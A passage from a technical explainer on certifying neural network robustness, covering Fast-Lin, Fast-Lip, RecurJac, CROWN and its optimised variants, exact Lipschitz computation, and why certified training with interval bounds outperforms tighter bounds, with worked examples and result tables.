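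Lyu and colleagues explain the comparison by treating interval arithmetic as a linear relaxation with two horizontal lines. For a ReLU whose input ranges from −1 to 3, these lines are at 0 and 3. Fast-Lin's upper line is never above the horizontal one, but its lower line is above zero for positive y and below zero for negative y, so neither lower line is tighter everywhere. Lyu and colleagues proved that linear bounds are never looser than interval bounds if each line is at least as tight as the corresponding horizontal line over the neuron's whole input range. Fast-Lin's lower line does not meet this condition, although a horizontal lower line at zero would.

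This mattered in one of their experiments, on a classifier for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs, that had been trained specifically to have good interval bounds. On 100 test images, with pixel changes of up to 8/255, interval arithmetic gave an average lower bound of 2.13 on the margin. A hybrid method used intervals for the hidden layers and unrolled only the last bound. Its average was −12.0 with CROWN's lower lines, some of which were sloped, and 2.15 with lines that met the condition.

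But a horizontal lower line is not always better. In the small network, it would replace the first neuron's contribution with zero, and the margin bound would be 2 − 2·epsilon, the same as from interval arithmetic. The certified radius would drop from 1.343 to 1.0.

A safer remedy is to compute both kinds of bound and keep the tighter one. The algorithm in *On the tightness of linear relaxation based robustness certification methods* does this for every neuron, taking the larger of the two lower bounds and the smaller of the two upper bounds, so its final result is never looser than interval arithmetic alone. This would completely fix the bound on the margin ReLU(x1 + x2 + 1) + 0.5, but it would not help the original small network, where Fast-Lin's bound is already tighter at every radius up to 1.5 and the remaining error comes from the slope of a single lower line.

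## Fast-Lip: bounding how fast the output can change

Fast-Lin encloses the margin between linear functions of the input. Fast-Lip, from the same paper, bounds the margin's slope instead. If the margin is 3 at the given input and can fall by at most 2 per unit of distance, no change to the input smaller than 1.5 can bring it to zero.

### From a slope to a radius

Take any input x in the l-p ball of radius epsilon around x0. The straight path from x0 to x stays inside the ball. On each short step along this path, the margin changes by at most the length of the step times the q-norm of the gradient, where 1/p + 1/q = 1 as in Fast-Lin's formula. If L is at least as large as this q-norm everywhere in the ball, then

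g(x) ≥ g(x0) − L · ‖x − x0‖p

The certified radius is therefore

min(g(x0)/L, epsilon)

A ReLU network has no gradient at inputs where a neuron switches on or off. The inequality still holds because the margin is continuous and piecewise linear, and L bounds the slope of every piece in the ball.

The CLEVER score puts a sampled estimate of the local Lipschitz constant L into this formula. Fast-Lip instead computes a proven upper bound on L, so its errors can only make the radius smaller than necessary.

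The certified radius also depends on the size of the ball. A larger ball usually contains steeper gradients, which raises L, but the certified radius cannot exceed the ball's own radius, epsilon. We can use binary search over epsilon to look for the best compromise.

### Multiplying the layer norms

A simple way to get a proved bound on L already existed. The operator norm of a weight matrix is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. A ReLU never increases the distance between two values, so the product of the layers' operator norms bounds the slope of the whole network. Szegedy and colleagues used this product in their 2013 paper on adversarial examples. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025) derives a version for the margin between two classes by replacing the last matrix with the difference between its rows for those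 classes.

The network from the previous section has the margin

g(x) = ReLU(x1 + x2 + 1) − ReLU(2·x1 + 5) + 7

with g(x0) = 3 at x0 = (0, 0). For l-infinity changes, a matrix's operator norm is its largest row sum of absolute values. The first layer's rows are (1, 1) and (2, 0), so its norm is 2. The output weights 1 and −1 also give 2. The product is 4 and the certified radius is 3/4 = 0.75, half of the exact radius of 1.5.

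This bound is global, meaning it holds for all inputs, so a program can compute it once and then certify any input by running the network and dividing the margin by L. But the product uses each layer's maximum stretch, even if the previous layer can never output a vector that is stretched that much. It also doesn't account for which neurons are off near x0. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) notes that the product can be arbitrarily loose compared with the local constant, and *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias* (2026) calls it the "trivial bound".

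Hein and Andriushchenko used a local Lipschitz constant in 2017, but only for networks with one hidden layer and a smooth activation function. Fast-Lip computes one for ReLU networks of any depth.

### Bounding each component of the gradient

Fast-Lip first runs Fast-Lin at the chosen epsilon to get the pre-activation bounds l and u, which show which neurons are always on, always off or unstable in the ball. In a network with one hidden layer, the gradient of the margin is

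w · Λ · W1

where w is the row of output weights and Λ is a diagonal matrix with 1 for each neuron that is on and 0 for each that is off. Only the unstable neurons' entries can vary within the ball.

Now consider a single component of the gradient, the slope with respect to input k. Each neuron i that is on contributes the product of its output weight and its weight from input k, w(i)·W1(i,k). Let C be the sum of these products over the neurons that are always on. To get the lowest possible slope, Fast-Lip switches on exactly those unstable neurons whose products are negative. To get the highest, it switches on those whose products are positive:

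C + (sum of negative products) ≤ slope ≤ C + (sum of positive products)

Both sums run over the unstable neurons only. The larger absolute value of the two limits is v(k), the steepest slope that input k could have. Fast-Lip repeats this for every input and uses the q-norm of the vector v as L:

L = (v(1)^q + v(2)^q + …)^(1/q)

For l-infinity changes, q is 1, so L is the sum of the entries of v. For l-1 changes, q is infinity, so L is the largest entry.

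Weng and colleagues call for this q-norm in their text, but their displayed formula omits the final power 1/q. The omission makes no difference when q = 1, but in the l-2 case the formula gives the square of the norm. For slopes of 0.2 and 0.1, the correct L is about 0.22 and the square is 0.05. Using the square would make the radius more than four times as large, with no guarantee that it is safe.

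In the small network, the first neuron is unstable for epsilon above 0.5 and the second is on for epsilon below 2.5. The second neuron contributes −2 to the slope with respect to x1 and the first contributes 0 or 1, so the slope lies between −2 and −1 and v(1) = 2. The slope with respect to x2 is 0 or 1, so v(2) = 1. Fast-Lip therefore gives L = 3 and certifies a radius of 1.0.

The true constant is smaller, at 2. The gradient is (−2, 0) if the first neuron is off and (−1, 1) if it is on, and the absolute values add up to 2 in both cases.

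| Bound on the slope | L | Certified l-infinity radius |
|---|---|---|
| Product of layer norms | 4 | 0.75 |
| Fast-Lip | 3 | 1.0 |
| True local constant | 2 | 1.5 |

Fast-Lin certified a radius of 1.343 for the same network. The true local constant gives the exact radius here only because the margin can fall at the full rate of 2 until it reaches zero.

### Carrying the limits through more layers

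In a deeper network, the gradient is a longer product, such as w · Λ2 · W2 · Λ1 · W1 for two hidden layers. Fast-Lip applies the same reasoning one layer at a time.

Fast-Lip works forward from the input, keeping a lower and an upper limit on the derivative of each value entering a layer with respect to each input. For the first layer, these derivatives are the weights in W1, so the two limits are equal. To reach the next layer, Fast-Lip multiplies each neuron's limits by the neuron's outgoing weight, and swaps the two results if the weight is negative. Suppose this gives a range from a to b. A neuron that is always on contributes between a and b, and one that is always off contributes nothing. An unstable neuron may contribute zero or any value in the range, so its lower limit is the smaller of a and 0, and its upper limit is the larger of b and 0. Adding these limits over all neurons gives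 the limits for the next layer. Applying the output weights then gives limits on the margin's gradient.

This is interval arithmetic applied to slopes instead of neuron values, and it loses information in a similar way. Suppose an unstable first-layer neuron with input weight 1 feeds two second-layer neurons that are always on, each with weight 1, and the margin is the first of these minus the second. The unstable neuron's effects on the margin cancel whether it is on or off. But Fast-Lip bounds the two second-layer derivatives separately. Each lies between 0 and 1, so the resulting bounds on their difference are −1 and 1. Reaching either bound would require the same neuron to be on along one path and off along the other.

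Weng and colleagues also describe doing the calculation backward from the output. This is faster for image classifiers because the margin is a single number, while an MNIST image has 784 pixels. It also avoids the error in this example, since the two output paths cancel before the first neuron's state matters. Unstable neurons in later layers can still cause similar errors.

### Why the bound is loose

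Even with one hidden layer, Fast-Lip's L can exceed the true local constant. One reason is that each entry of v is computed from the on/off pattern that is worst for that entry, and these patterns may contradict each other. In the small network, the slope with respect to x1 has size 2 only if the first neuron is off, while the slope with respect to x2 has size 1 only if it is on. Fast-Lip still adds the two sizes and gets 3.

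Searching for a single pattern that maximises the whole sum would avoid this, but Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang showed in 2018 that for networks with one hidden layer the search is equivalent to Max-Cut, the NP-hard problem of dividing a graph's points into two groups with as many connections as possible between them. Maximising a single component only requires checking signs.

The other reason is that Fast-Lip treats unstable neurons as independent. For example, the function ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) equals x, so its slope is 1 everywhere. Both neurons are unstable in any ball around x = 0. They are never both on at the same input, but Fast-Lip allows for that case and bounds the slope by 2.

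Both problems get worse with depth. Each layer multiplies the previous layer's ranges by its weights and sums the results, combining extremes that may never occur together. Fast-Lin's bounds l and u also widen from layer to layer, so neurons in the last few layers of a deep network are likely to be unstable, as Weng and colleagues point out. Each unstable neuron extends the range of possible contributions to include zero.

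Fast-Lip's local bound can be looser than the global product of layer norms. On a four-layer MNIST network with 1,024 neurons in each hidden layer, the product certified an average l-2 radius of 0.177, and Fast-Lip certified 0.065. Since both values of L are valid, a user can take the smaller one.

### Why l-1 changes suit the method

For l-1 changes, L is the largest entry of v rather than the sum of its entries, so the worst patterns of different inputs don't need to agree. With one hidden layer, this removes the error from contradictory patterns. Since l and u are exact for that layer, the only remaining source of error is the assumption that unstable neurons are independent.

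Fast-Lin can lose accuracy here, because it pays for every unstable neuron at once. Consider the margin

g(x) = 2 − ReLU(x1) − ReLU(x2) − ReLU(x3)

at x0 = (0, 0, 0). In an l-1 ball of radius epsilon, each neuron's input lies between −epsilon and epsilon. Fast-Lin replaces each ReLU with its upper line, (xi + epsilon)/2. The three constants lower the bound by 1.5·epsilon, and the sloped parts lower it by at most another 0.5·epsilon. The bound is 2 − 2·epsilon, so Fast-Lin certifies a radius of 1. The upper lines for all three neurons have to cover the case xi = epsilon, although an l-1 change can push only one neuron that far.

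Fast-Lip bounds each slope between −1 and 0. The largest absolute value is 1, so L = 1 and the certified radius is 2. This radius is exact, since the input (2, 0, 0) brings the margin to zero. For l-infinity changes, both methods give the exact radius of 2/3.

In experiments on an MNIST network with one hidden layer of 1,024 neurons, Fast-Lip's average l-1 radius for random target classes was 5.10, compared with 3.88 for Fast-Lin. Fast-Lin gave larger radii on the deeper networks of that width.

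A correct local constant may still give a radius well below r0. In the small network with l-1 changes, Fast-Lip finds the true constant, 2, for epsilon between 1 and 2.5, and certifies a radius of 1.5, while r0 is 3. The slope has size 2 only in the part of the ball where the first neuron is off, but the formula applies 2 over the whole distance from x0.

### Measuring the error against exact constants

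The looseness of Fast-Lip's constants can be measured against the exact ones. *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks* (Jordan and Dimakis, 2020) introduced LipMIP, which computes the exact constants for l-1 and l-infinity changes. It encodes the network and its gradient calculation as a mixed-integer program, with binary variables for the on/off states. The states must therefore be consistent with an actual input, which Fast-Lip does not require.

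An exact method also has to handle the points where neurons switch. Jordan and Dimakis give the example 2x − ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), which equals x. At x = 0, the software library PyTorch sets both ReLU slopes to zero and returns a derivative of 2 instead of 1. Jordan and Dimakis proved that such errors do not affect LipMIP's result, except on a set of networks that randomly chosen weights have zero probability of producing.

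They compared several methods on small networks with three hidden layers. One group of networks distinguished handwritten ones from sevens, and the regions were l-infinity balls of radius 0.1. The other group used synthetic data with ten inputs, and the region was the unit cube. The comparison included LipLP, which lets LipMIP's binary variables take fractional values, and LipSDP, a 2019 method that uses semidefinite programming, a form of optimisation over matrices that is slower than linear programming. The table gives the average error in L.

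| Method | Digits | Synthetic data | Time per digit network |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVER (estimate) | −37% | +28% | 21 s |
| LipMIP (exact) | 0% | 0% | 69 s |
| LipLP | +39% | +362% | 0.23 s |
| Fast-Lip | +63% | +388% | 0.002 s |
| LipSDP | +114% | +39% | 21 s |
| Product of layer norms | +213% | +997% | under 0.001 s |

A constant that is 63% too high reduces g(x0)/L to about 61% of what the true constant would give. A constant that is 37% too low, as CLEVER's was on the digits, increases the ratio by about 59% and can produce an unsafe radius. Fast-Lip gave a useful bound on the small balls in two milliseconds. Over the unit cube, where more neurons can switch, its constant was nearly five times the true one.

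LipSDP's results depend on the norm because it bounds slopes for l-2 changes, and converting such a bound to l-infinity multiplies it by the square root of the number of inputs. That factor is 28 for an MNIST image but only about 3.2 for ten inputs, which probably explains much of the difference between the two columns.

Jordan and Dimakis also proved that, if the Exponential Time Hypothesis holds, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an estimate of L that is accurate to within a factor that grows almost in proportion to the size of the network.

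### Using signs to tighten the gradient

*RecurJac* (Zhang, Zhang and Hsieh, 2018) introduced a tighter successor to Fast-Lip. RecurJac starts at the output and looks for hidden neurons whose effect on the margin has a known sign. Suppose a higher output from some unstable neuron can only raise the margin. To find the largest possible slope with respect to a unit in the previous layer, RecurJac switches the neuron on if the weight connecting the two is positive and off if it is negative. With the neuron's state fixed, RecurJac can multiply its incoming and outgoing weights together, which leaves a gradient problem with one layer fewer. It then repeats the procedure. Where the sign of a neuron's effect is unknown, it uses intervals instead.

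RecurJac uses signs again when it adds up the components for l-infinity changes. In the small network, let s be 1 if the first neuron is on and 0 if it is off. The slope with respect to x1 is s − 2, which is always negative, and the slope with respect to x2 is s, which is never negative. The sum of their absolute values is therefore (2 − s) + s = 2. Because s cancels, RecurJac finds the true constant and certifies the exact radius of 1.5 without knowing whether the neuron is on.

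Zhang and colleagues also showed how to avoid applying the largest L to the whole distance. They compute a separate L for each of a series of growing balls, and apply each L only to the stretch of the path between that ball and the previous one. For the small network with l-infinity changes, Fast-Lip's L is 2 up to a distance of 0.5 and 3 beyond it. The margin can fall by at most 1 over the first stretch, and falling by the remaining 2 takes at least another 2/3, so the certified radius rises from 1.0 to about 1.17.

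On MNIST networks with 1,024 neurons per hidden layer, RecurJac certified larger average l-infinity radii than Fast-Lip. The figures below are for random target classes. Adversarial training means training the network on attacked images to make it more robust.

| Network | Training | Fast-Lip | RecurJac | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 layers | ordinary | 0.0237 | 0.0287 | 21% |
| 3 layers | adversarial | 0.118 | 0.138 | 17% |
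| 4 layers | ordinary | 0.0188 | 0.0240 | 27% |
| 4 layers | adversarial | 0.0527 | 0.0860 | 63% |

Another entry in the paper's comparison looks doubtful. For the runner-up class on the ordinary three-layer network, the paper lists 0.02256 for RecurJac and 0.01802 for Fast-Lip. Weng and colleagues had published the same two numbers for Fast-Lin and Fast-Lip on a network with one hidden layer, so this may be a copying error.

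For a network with H layers, RecurJac takes at most about H times as long as Fast-Lip. It also works for activation functions other than ReLU, including sigmoid and tanh, because it needs only a range for each neuron's slope.

### Sloped lines for slopes

RecurJac still uses constant bounds when a neuron is unstable and its effect on the margin may have either sign. *Efficiently Computing Local Lipschitz Constants of Neural Networks via Bound Propagation* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2022) replaces these with sloped lines, as Fast-Lin does for neuron values. Let J be the derivative of the output with respect to the neuron's output, and suppose J lies between −1.5 and 1.5. Multiplying J by the neuron's unknown state gives at most max(J, 0), which is a ReLU of J. RecurJac bounds this product by 1.5 for every J. The line (J + 1.5)/2 is also an upper bound, and it gives 0.75 at J = 0. Because this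 bound depends on J, effects in different layers can partly cancel. Shi and colleagues proved that no other straight line gives a tighter bound over this range.

They then added branch and bound, which splits unstable neurons as Reluplex does and bounds each case separately until time runs out. On 100 MNIST images and a three-layer network, the average l-infinity constants were 3,257 from the layer-norm product, 1,091 from RecurJac, 688 from the new lines and 397 with up to a minute of splitting. LipMIP reached its two-minute limit with a valid upper bound of 14,219, which is looser than the layer-norm product. On a six-layer convolutional network for CIFAR-10, the product was about 365 million, RecurJac's relaxation gave 12.5 million and the new lines gave 1.05 million. Even this last constant is probably too large for a useful certificate.

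Bounds on gradients have uses besides robustness. Shi and colleagues used them to prove, for 58 of 100 test cases, that an income classifier's score always rises with a person's education level. *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (2025) computes linear bounds on the gradients of networks that certify the safety of control systems, where the proof depends on the gradient.

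### Methods of 2025 and 2026

Much recent work starts from LipSDP, whose matrix problem grows with the depth of the network. ECLipsE, from 2024, breaks this problem into one step per layer. Its faster variant, ECLipsE-Fast, replaces the optimisation with a formula. *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) places ECLipsE-Fast between the product of the layer norms and LipSDP in tightness. *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* (2026) describes EP-LipSDP, which rewrites the original LipSDP problem in terms of eigenvalues and keeps its optimal bound.

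*ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (2025) is closer in purpose to Fast-Lip. It uses the range of inputs in a chosen region to narrow the possible slopes of each neuron, then carries this information through the layers, with computation proportional to depth. On very small regions, its bounds came close to the norm of the gradient at the centre, the lowest value any valid bound could take. *ExLipBaB* (2026) computes exact Lipschitz constants by applying branch and bound to networks built from any piecewise linear functions, and returns valid upper and lower bounds if it stops early.

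Another approach is to design networks with a known Lipschitz constant, which avoids the need for a tight analysis after training. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) reviews ten years of this work. Certifying an input takes a single run of such a network, as it does with the product of the layers' norms, but the design has to keep the constant small and the margins large enough for the radius to be useful. Fast-Lip and its successors can be applied to a network already trained without such constraints.

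## CROWN: choosing the lower line for each neuron

Fast-Lin gives both lines of an unstable ReLU the same slope. This saves computation, but on the small two-neuron network the lower line kept Fast-Lin from finding the exact radius. CROWN lets the two slopes differ. *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018) introduced the method a few months after Fast-Lin.

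### A theorem for any pair of lines

Suppose each neuron has pre-activation bounds l and u and two straight lines that enclose its activation function σ between them:

αL·(y + βL) ≤ σ(y) ≤ αU·(y + βU) whenever l ≤ y ≤ u

The α's are slopes and the β's shift the lines sideways. Each neuron can have its own values for all four. Given these lines, CROWN's general theorem provides formulas for two linear functions of the input that bound each network output from below and above throughout the ball.

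To get the lower function for a three-layer network with one output, start with the weights W3 of the last layer. If a second-layer neuron's weight is positive or zero, multiply it by the slope of that neuron's lower line, αL. If the weight is negative, multiply it by αU, because a larger activation then lowers the output. The products form the row vector Ω2, and the vector Θ2 records the shift β of whichever line each neuron received. Multiplying Ω2 by W2 gives the combined weights of the first-layer neurons, and the same step turns these into Ω1 and Θ1. Finally, Ω0 = Ω1 · W1, and

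output ≥ Ω0 · x + b3 + Ω2 · (b2 + Θ2) + Ω1 · (b1 + Θ1)

The upper function has the same form, but the choice of lines is reversed. With Λ for the coefficients and Δ for the shifts,

output ≤ Λ0 · x + b3 + Λ2 · (b2 + Δ2) + Λ1 · (b1 + Δ1)

The proof replaces activations with lines one layer at a time, as in Fast-Lin. It assumes only that the lines bound σ from above and below, so the theorem also covers activation functions with no linear pieces.

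Fast-Lin is the special case in which αL and αU both equal d = u/(u − l), with βL = 0 and βU = −l. The signs of the combined weights then affect only the shifts, so Λ0 and Ω0 are identical. When the slopes differ, the signs also determine which slope applies to each neuron, so the upper and lower bounding functions need separate coefficient matrices.

The rest of the procedure is the same as in Fast-Lin, including the binary search for the radius. In the main text, Zhang and colleagues test a ball by subtracting the rival class's upper bound from the predicted class's lower bound. In a footnote, they recommend Fast-Lin's tighter approach, which merges the two scores into a single margin before bounding it.

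### Choosing the slope by area

For an unstable ReLU, CROWN keeps Fast-Lin's upper line but allows the lower line to be a·y for any slope a from 0 to 1. No slope is best for every y. A slope of 1 matches the ReLU for positive y but lies below it for negative y, while a slope of 0 matches it for negative y but lies below it for positive y.

CROWN chooses the slope that minimises the area between the line and the ReLU. To the left of zero, the ReLU is 0 and the line is a·y, so the area between them is a triangle of size a·l²/2. To the right, the ReLU is y, and the triangle has size (1 − a)·u²/2. Together they are

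a·l²/2 + (1 − a)·u²/2 = u²/2 + a·(l² − u²)/2

The area is linear in a, so its minimum lies at an end of the range. If u is larger than |l|, the area shrinks as a grows, so the adaptive lower slope is 1. If u is smaller than |l|, the adaptive lower slope is 0. If the two are equal, every slope gives the same area, and CROWN uses 1.

The area between the upper line and the ReLU is u·|l|/2 for both methods. Fast-Lin's lower line adds another u·|l|/2, for a total of u·|l|. CROWN's lower line adds l²/2 or u²/2, whichever is smaller. For l = −1 and u = 3, Fast-Lin's lines enclose an area of 3 and CROWN's enclose 2. The reduction in area approaches one half for a barely unstable neuron and disappears when u = |l|.

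The small network has the margin g(x) = ReLU(x1 + x2 + 1) − ReLU(2·x1 + 5) + 7 at x0 = (0, 0). At epsilon = 1, the first neuron has l = −1 and u = 3, so CROWN sets a = 1. The second neuron is always on. The lower function is therefore

g(x) ≥ (x1 + x2 + 1) − (2·x1 + 5) + 7 = −x1 + x2 + 3

The lower function's minimum over the ball is 1, which is the true minimum of the margin. Fast-Lin's lower bound was only 0.75. The upper function is the same as Fast-Lin's, −1.25·x1 + 0.75·x2 + 3.5, with a maximum of 5.5. The two functions now have different coefficients, Ω0 = (−1, 1) and Λ0 = (−1.25, 0.75).

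For any epsilon between 0.5 and 2.5, a lower line with slope a gives the bound a + 2 − 2·epsilon. The first neuron has u = 1 + 2·epsilon and |l| = 2·epsilon − 1. Since u is always larger than |l|, CROWN chooses a = 1. The bound is then 3 − 2·epsilon, which reaches zero at epsilon = 1.5. CROWN therefore certifies the exact radius of 1.5, while Fast-Lin certifies 1.343.

### When the smallest area gives a worse bound

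CROWN succeeds on the small network because the worst input sends the value 1 into the first neuron, where the line with slope 1 has no error. The area rule does not use this information. It chooses the slope with the smallest average error, because dividing the area by u − l gives the line's average error when every value between l and u counts equally. The bound, however, depends only on the error at the worst input.

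If the output is a single ReLU whose input ranges from −1 to 3, the rule makes the worst possible choice:

| Slope a | Area between line and ReLU | Lower bound on the output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (CROWN) | 0.5 | −1 |
| 0.75 (Fast-Lin) | 1.5 | −0.75 |
| 0 | 4.5 | 0 (exact) |

a·y is smallest at y = −1, where a line with slope 1 is furthest below the ReLU. The line with the largest area between it and the ReLU equals the ReLU at that point.

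This can make CROWN's certified radius smaller than Fast-Lin's. The margin ReLU(x1 + x2 + 1) + 0.5 at x0 = (0, 0) is never below 0.5, so no change to the input can alter the decision. Fast-Lin certifies a radius of about 0.81, and CROWN certifies 0.75. A lower line with slope 0 would certify every radius. CROWN's bound is also looser on the small network if a program bounds the two class scores separately. At epsilon = 1, the lower bound on their difference is −0.75 with Fast-Lin and −1 with CROWN.

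Sometimes neither 0 nor 1 is a good slope. Take one input and the margin

g(x) = ReLU(x) − x/2 + 0.3

at x0 = 0, where a second neuron that is always on can supply the term −x/2. This margin equals |x|/2 + 0.3, so it is never below 0.3. A lower line with slope 1 gives the bound 0.3 − epsilon/2, and so does one with slope 0. Both certify a radius of only 0.6. With slope 1/2, the terms in x cancel and the bound is exactly 0.3 for every epsilon. Fast-Lin uses that slope here, because l = −epsilon and u = epsilon.

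CROWN is therefore not guaranteed to certify a larger radius than Fast-Lin on a given input, although its average radii in the 2018 tables were 8% to 28% larger.

### Optimising the slopes for the final bound

These examples suggest choosing each slope for its effect on the final bound. In the small network, the bound a + 2 − 2·epsilon rises with a, so the best slope is 1. For the margin ReLU(x1 + x2 + 1) + 0.5, the bound 0.5 − a·(2·epsilon − 1) falls as a rises, so the best slope is 0. In a larger network, a program can compute the bound's gradient with respect to all the slopes at once and adjust them by gradient ascent, moving any slope that leaves the range from 0 to 1 back to the nearest end. Every slope in this range is valid, so the search still returns a proved bound if it ends before finding the best slopes.

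Lyu, Ko and colleagues (2019) developed a method of this kind in *Fastened CROWN*. They first proved that a linear program cannot improve on CROWN's bound without changing its lines, provided that each neuron has one lower and one upper line and that the bounds on all later neurons use these same lines. A better bound has to come from different lines or from using several lower lines for the same neuron at once, and the second option requires a solver.

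Lyu and colleagues also showed that under this condition a tighter line never makes the final bound looser. They call a line tighter than another only if it is closer to the activation function everywhere between l and u. The result doesn't help choose the slope for an unstable ReLU, because no line through the origin with a slope from 0 to 1 is tighter than any other in this sense.

Their method, also called FROWN, lets each later neuron use its own lines for the neurons before it. Suppose a first-layer neuron receives x1 + x2 + 1 and feeds two neurons in the next layer. One receives the small network's margin, and the other receives ReLU(x1 + x2 + 1) + 0.5. At epsilon = 1, a shared slope a gives them the lower limits a and 0.5 − a, so improving one worsens the other. Separate slopes of 1 and 0 give the exact limits, 1 and 0.5.

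For each neuron, FROWN uses gradient steps to find the earlier-layer slopes that give the tightest limits. Lyu and colleagues compared it with CROWN and with a linear program that used two lower lines for each ReLU. The table gives average certified l-infinity radii on MNIST.

| Network | CROWN | FROWN | Linear program |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 layers, 20 neurons each | 0.0261 | 0.0278 (+7%) | 0.0287 (+10%) |
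| 20 layers, 20 neurons each | 0.0183 | 0.0240 (+31%) | 0.0245 (+34%) |
| 5 layers, 100 neurons each | 0.0261 | 0.0276 (+6%) | 0.0278 (+7%) |
| 7 layers, 100 neurons each | 0.0241 | 0.0258 (+7%) | no result in time |

The gain was largest for the 20-layer network. FROWN's radii were close to the linear program's, and it took far less time to compute them. On the five-layer network with 100 neurons per layer, it took about 10 seconds per image, compared with 446 seconds for the linear program.

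The gains were smaller on CIFAR-10 networks with 2,048 neurons per layer, where Lyu and colleagues saved time by optimising the slopes for groups of neurons together. The l-infinity radius rose by 4% with four layers, 1% with six and 9% with eight. For l-2 changes on the six-layer network, FROWN's average radius was 0.6% smaller than CROWN's.

*Fast and Complete* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) introduced the version now known as alpha-CROWN, which optimises the slopes for the final bound. An earlier layer's slopes affect the pre-activation bounds l and u of later neurons, which determine those neurons' upper lines and the error those lines introduce. Alpha-CROWN includes this effect when it computes how the final bound changes with each slope, so the search also tightens l and u in the hidden layers.

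This allows alpha-CROWN to give a tighter bound than a linear program. If l and u stay fixed, the best possible slopes give exactly the same bound as a linear program with both lower lines, y and 0. But the linear program has to keep l and u fixed, because treating them as variables would make it nonlinear. In an example that Xu and colleagues plot, the linear program's bound was much tighter than alpha-CROWN's at first, but gradient steps quickly made alpha-CROWN's bound the tighter one. A new linear program, built with the improved l and u, gave a slightly tighter bound still.

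The published formula for the optimised lower bound contains a misprint. It takes the minimum over the slopes instead of the maximum. The minimum would still be a valid lower bound, but it would be the loosest one available.

Xu and colleagues measured the benefit inside an exact verifier based on branch and bound. On the deepest of three CIFAR-10 networks, their verifier averaged 82 seconds per test and left 1.6% of the tests unsettled after an hour, while the best verifier based on linear programs averaged 1,846 seconds and left 18.4% unsettled. Better slopes explain only part of this difference, because the new verifier also processed hundreds of cases at once on a graphics processor. Its advantage was smaller over another verifier that used a graphics processor and no linear programs. That verifier averaged 230 seconds on the deepest network, and the two were about equally fast on the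 hardest tests for the smallest network (628 seconds, against 634 for the new one). Xu and colleagues also analysed the parts of their system separately and concluded that the optimised bounds were crucial.

Research on adjustable lines continues. *Shifting-based Optimizable Linear Relaxations for General Activation Functions* (2026) develops them for activation functions other than ReLU.

### A jump that hinders training

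The adaptive rule causes a different problem when CROWN is used in training. Certified training uses the certificate's bounds to compute the worst loss that any change in the ball could cause, and adjusts the weights to reduce it. The adjustments follow the gradient, so the bounds should change gradually as the weights change. But CROWN's bounds can jump, because the lower slope switches between 0 and 1 when u = |l|.

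*On the Paradox of Certified Training* (Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues, 2021) gives a minimal example. The input x ranges from −1 to 1, and the output is ReLU(x + w) + 1, where w is a trainable parameter. The neuron's limits are l = w − 1 and u = w + 1. For w between −1 and 0, CROWN uses slope 0, which gives a lower bound of 1 on the output. For w between 0 and 1, it uses slope 1, which gives a lower bound of w.

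| w | True minimum | CROWN | Fast-Lin |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.625 |
| just below 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| just above 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.625 |

The true minimum stays at 1 over this range, so the drop comes entirely from the rule. This is another case in which the slope with the smaller area gives the worse bound. To the left of zero, CROWN's bound is flat, so its gradient does not show that a slightly larger w will reduce the bound from 1 to 0.

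Fast-Lin's slope, u/(u − l), changes gradually instead of jumping. It approaches 1 as l approaches zero and 0 as u approaches zero, so Fast-Lin's lines approach those of a stable neuron. Jovanović and colleagues proved that the bounds from Fast-Lin and interval arithmetic are continuous in the weights.

They then compared five kinds of bounds by training networks with each on four image datasets and certifying each network with the bounds used to train it. The table gives the share of MNIST test images certified against pixel changes of up to 0.3, for a three-layer convolutional network and a five-layer fully connected one. To measure tightness, they applied each method to an ordinarily trained network, plotted the share of images it certified at each radius, and took the area under the curve.

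| Bounds used in training | Tightness | Can jump | Convolutional | Fully connected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interval arithmetic | 0.73 | no | 86.8% | 74.0% |
| Intervals for unstable neurons only | 1.76 | yes | 83.7% | 57.0% |
| Intervals for hidden layers, CROWN for the output | 2.15 | yes | 75.4% | 70.5% |
| Fast-Lin | 3.00 | no | 69.8% | 64.2% |
| CROWN | 3.36 | yes | 70.2% | 57.3% |

Interval arithmetic gave the best results even though its bounds were the loosest, which is the paradox in the paper's title. The paradox held in nearly every other comparison, and repeating a subset of the experiments with other initial weights, learning rates and optimisers led to the same conclusions.

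The jump cannot be the only cause, because Fast-Lin has no jump and did about as badly as CROWN on the convolutional network. But on the other four networks where both methods produced results, Fast-Lin did better than CROWN despite its looser bounds, which is consistent with the jump doing some harm.

Jovanović and colleagues identified a second cause, which they call sensitivity. They move the first-layer weights along a straight line and examine how complicated the bound is as a function of distance. With interval arithmetic, this function is piecewise linear. Fast-Lin and CROWN both use the ratio u/(u − l), and adding and multiplying many such ratios produces fractions of high degree. For two hidden layers of 100 neurons, the paper's formula allows a degree up to 60,000. This is a worst-case limit, but such functions can have many local optima where training gets stuck.

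The jump in CROWN is hard to remove. Using a slope of 1 for all unstable neurons removes the switch at u = |l| but creates a jump at u = 0, where a neuron becomes always off and its lower line changes from y to 0. Keeping the line y even for neurons that are always off makes the bounds continuous but much looser. Both versions trained worse networks than CROWN. Jovanović and colleagues also tried switching gradually between lines, but none of their modifications outperformed interval arithmetic.

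A more successful approach combined CROWN bounds with interval bounds. CROWN-IBP, from *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks*, computes the hidden-layer limits with interval arithmetic. It starts training with a CROWN bound on the output and gradually replaces it with the interval bound. Jovanović and colleagues note that CROWN-IBP often outperforms training with intervals alone.

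### Smoothing the training loss

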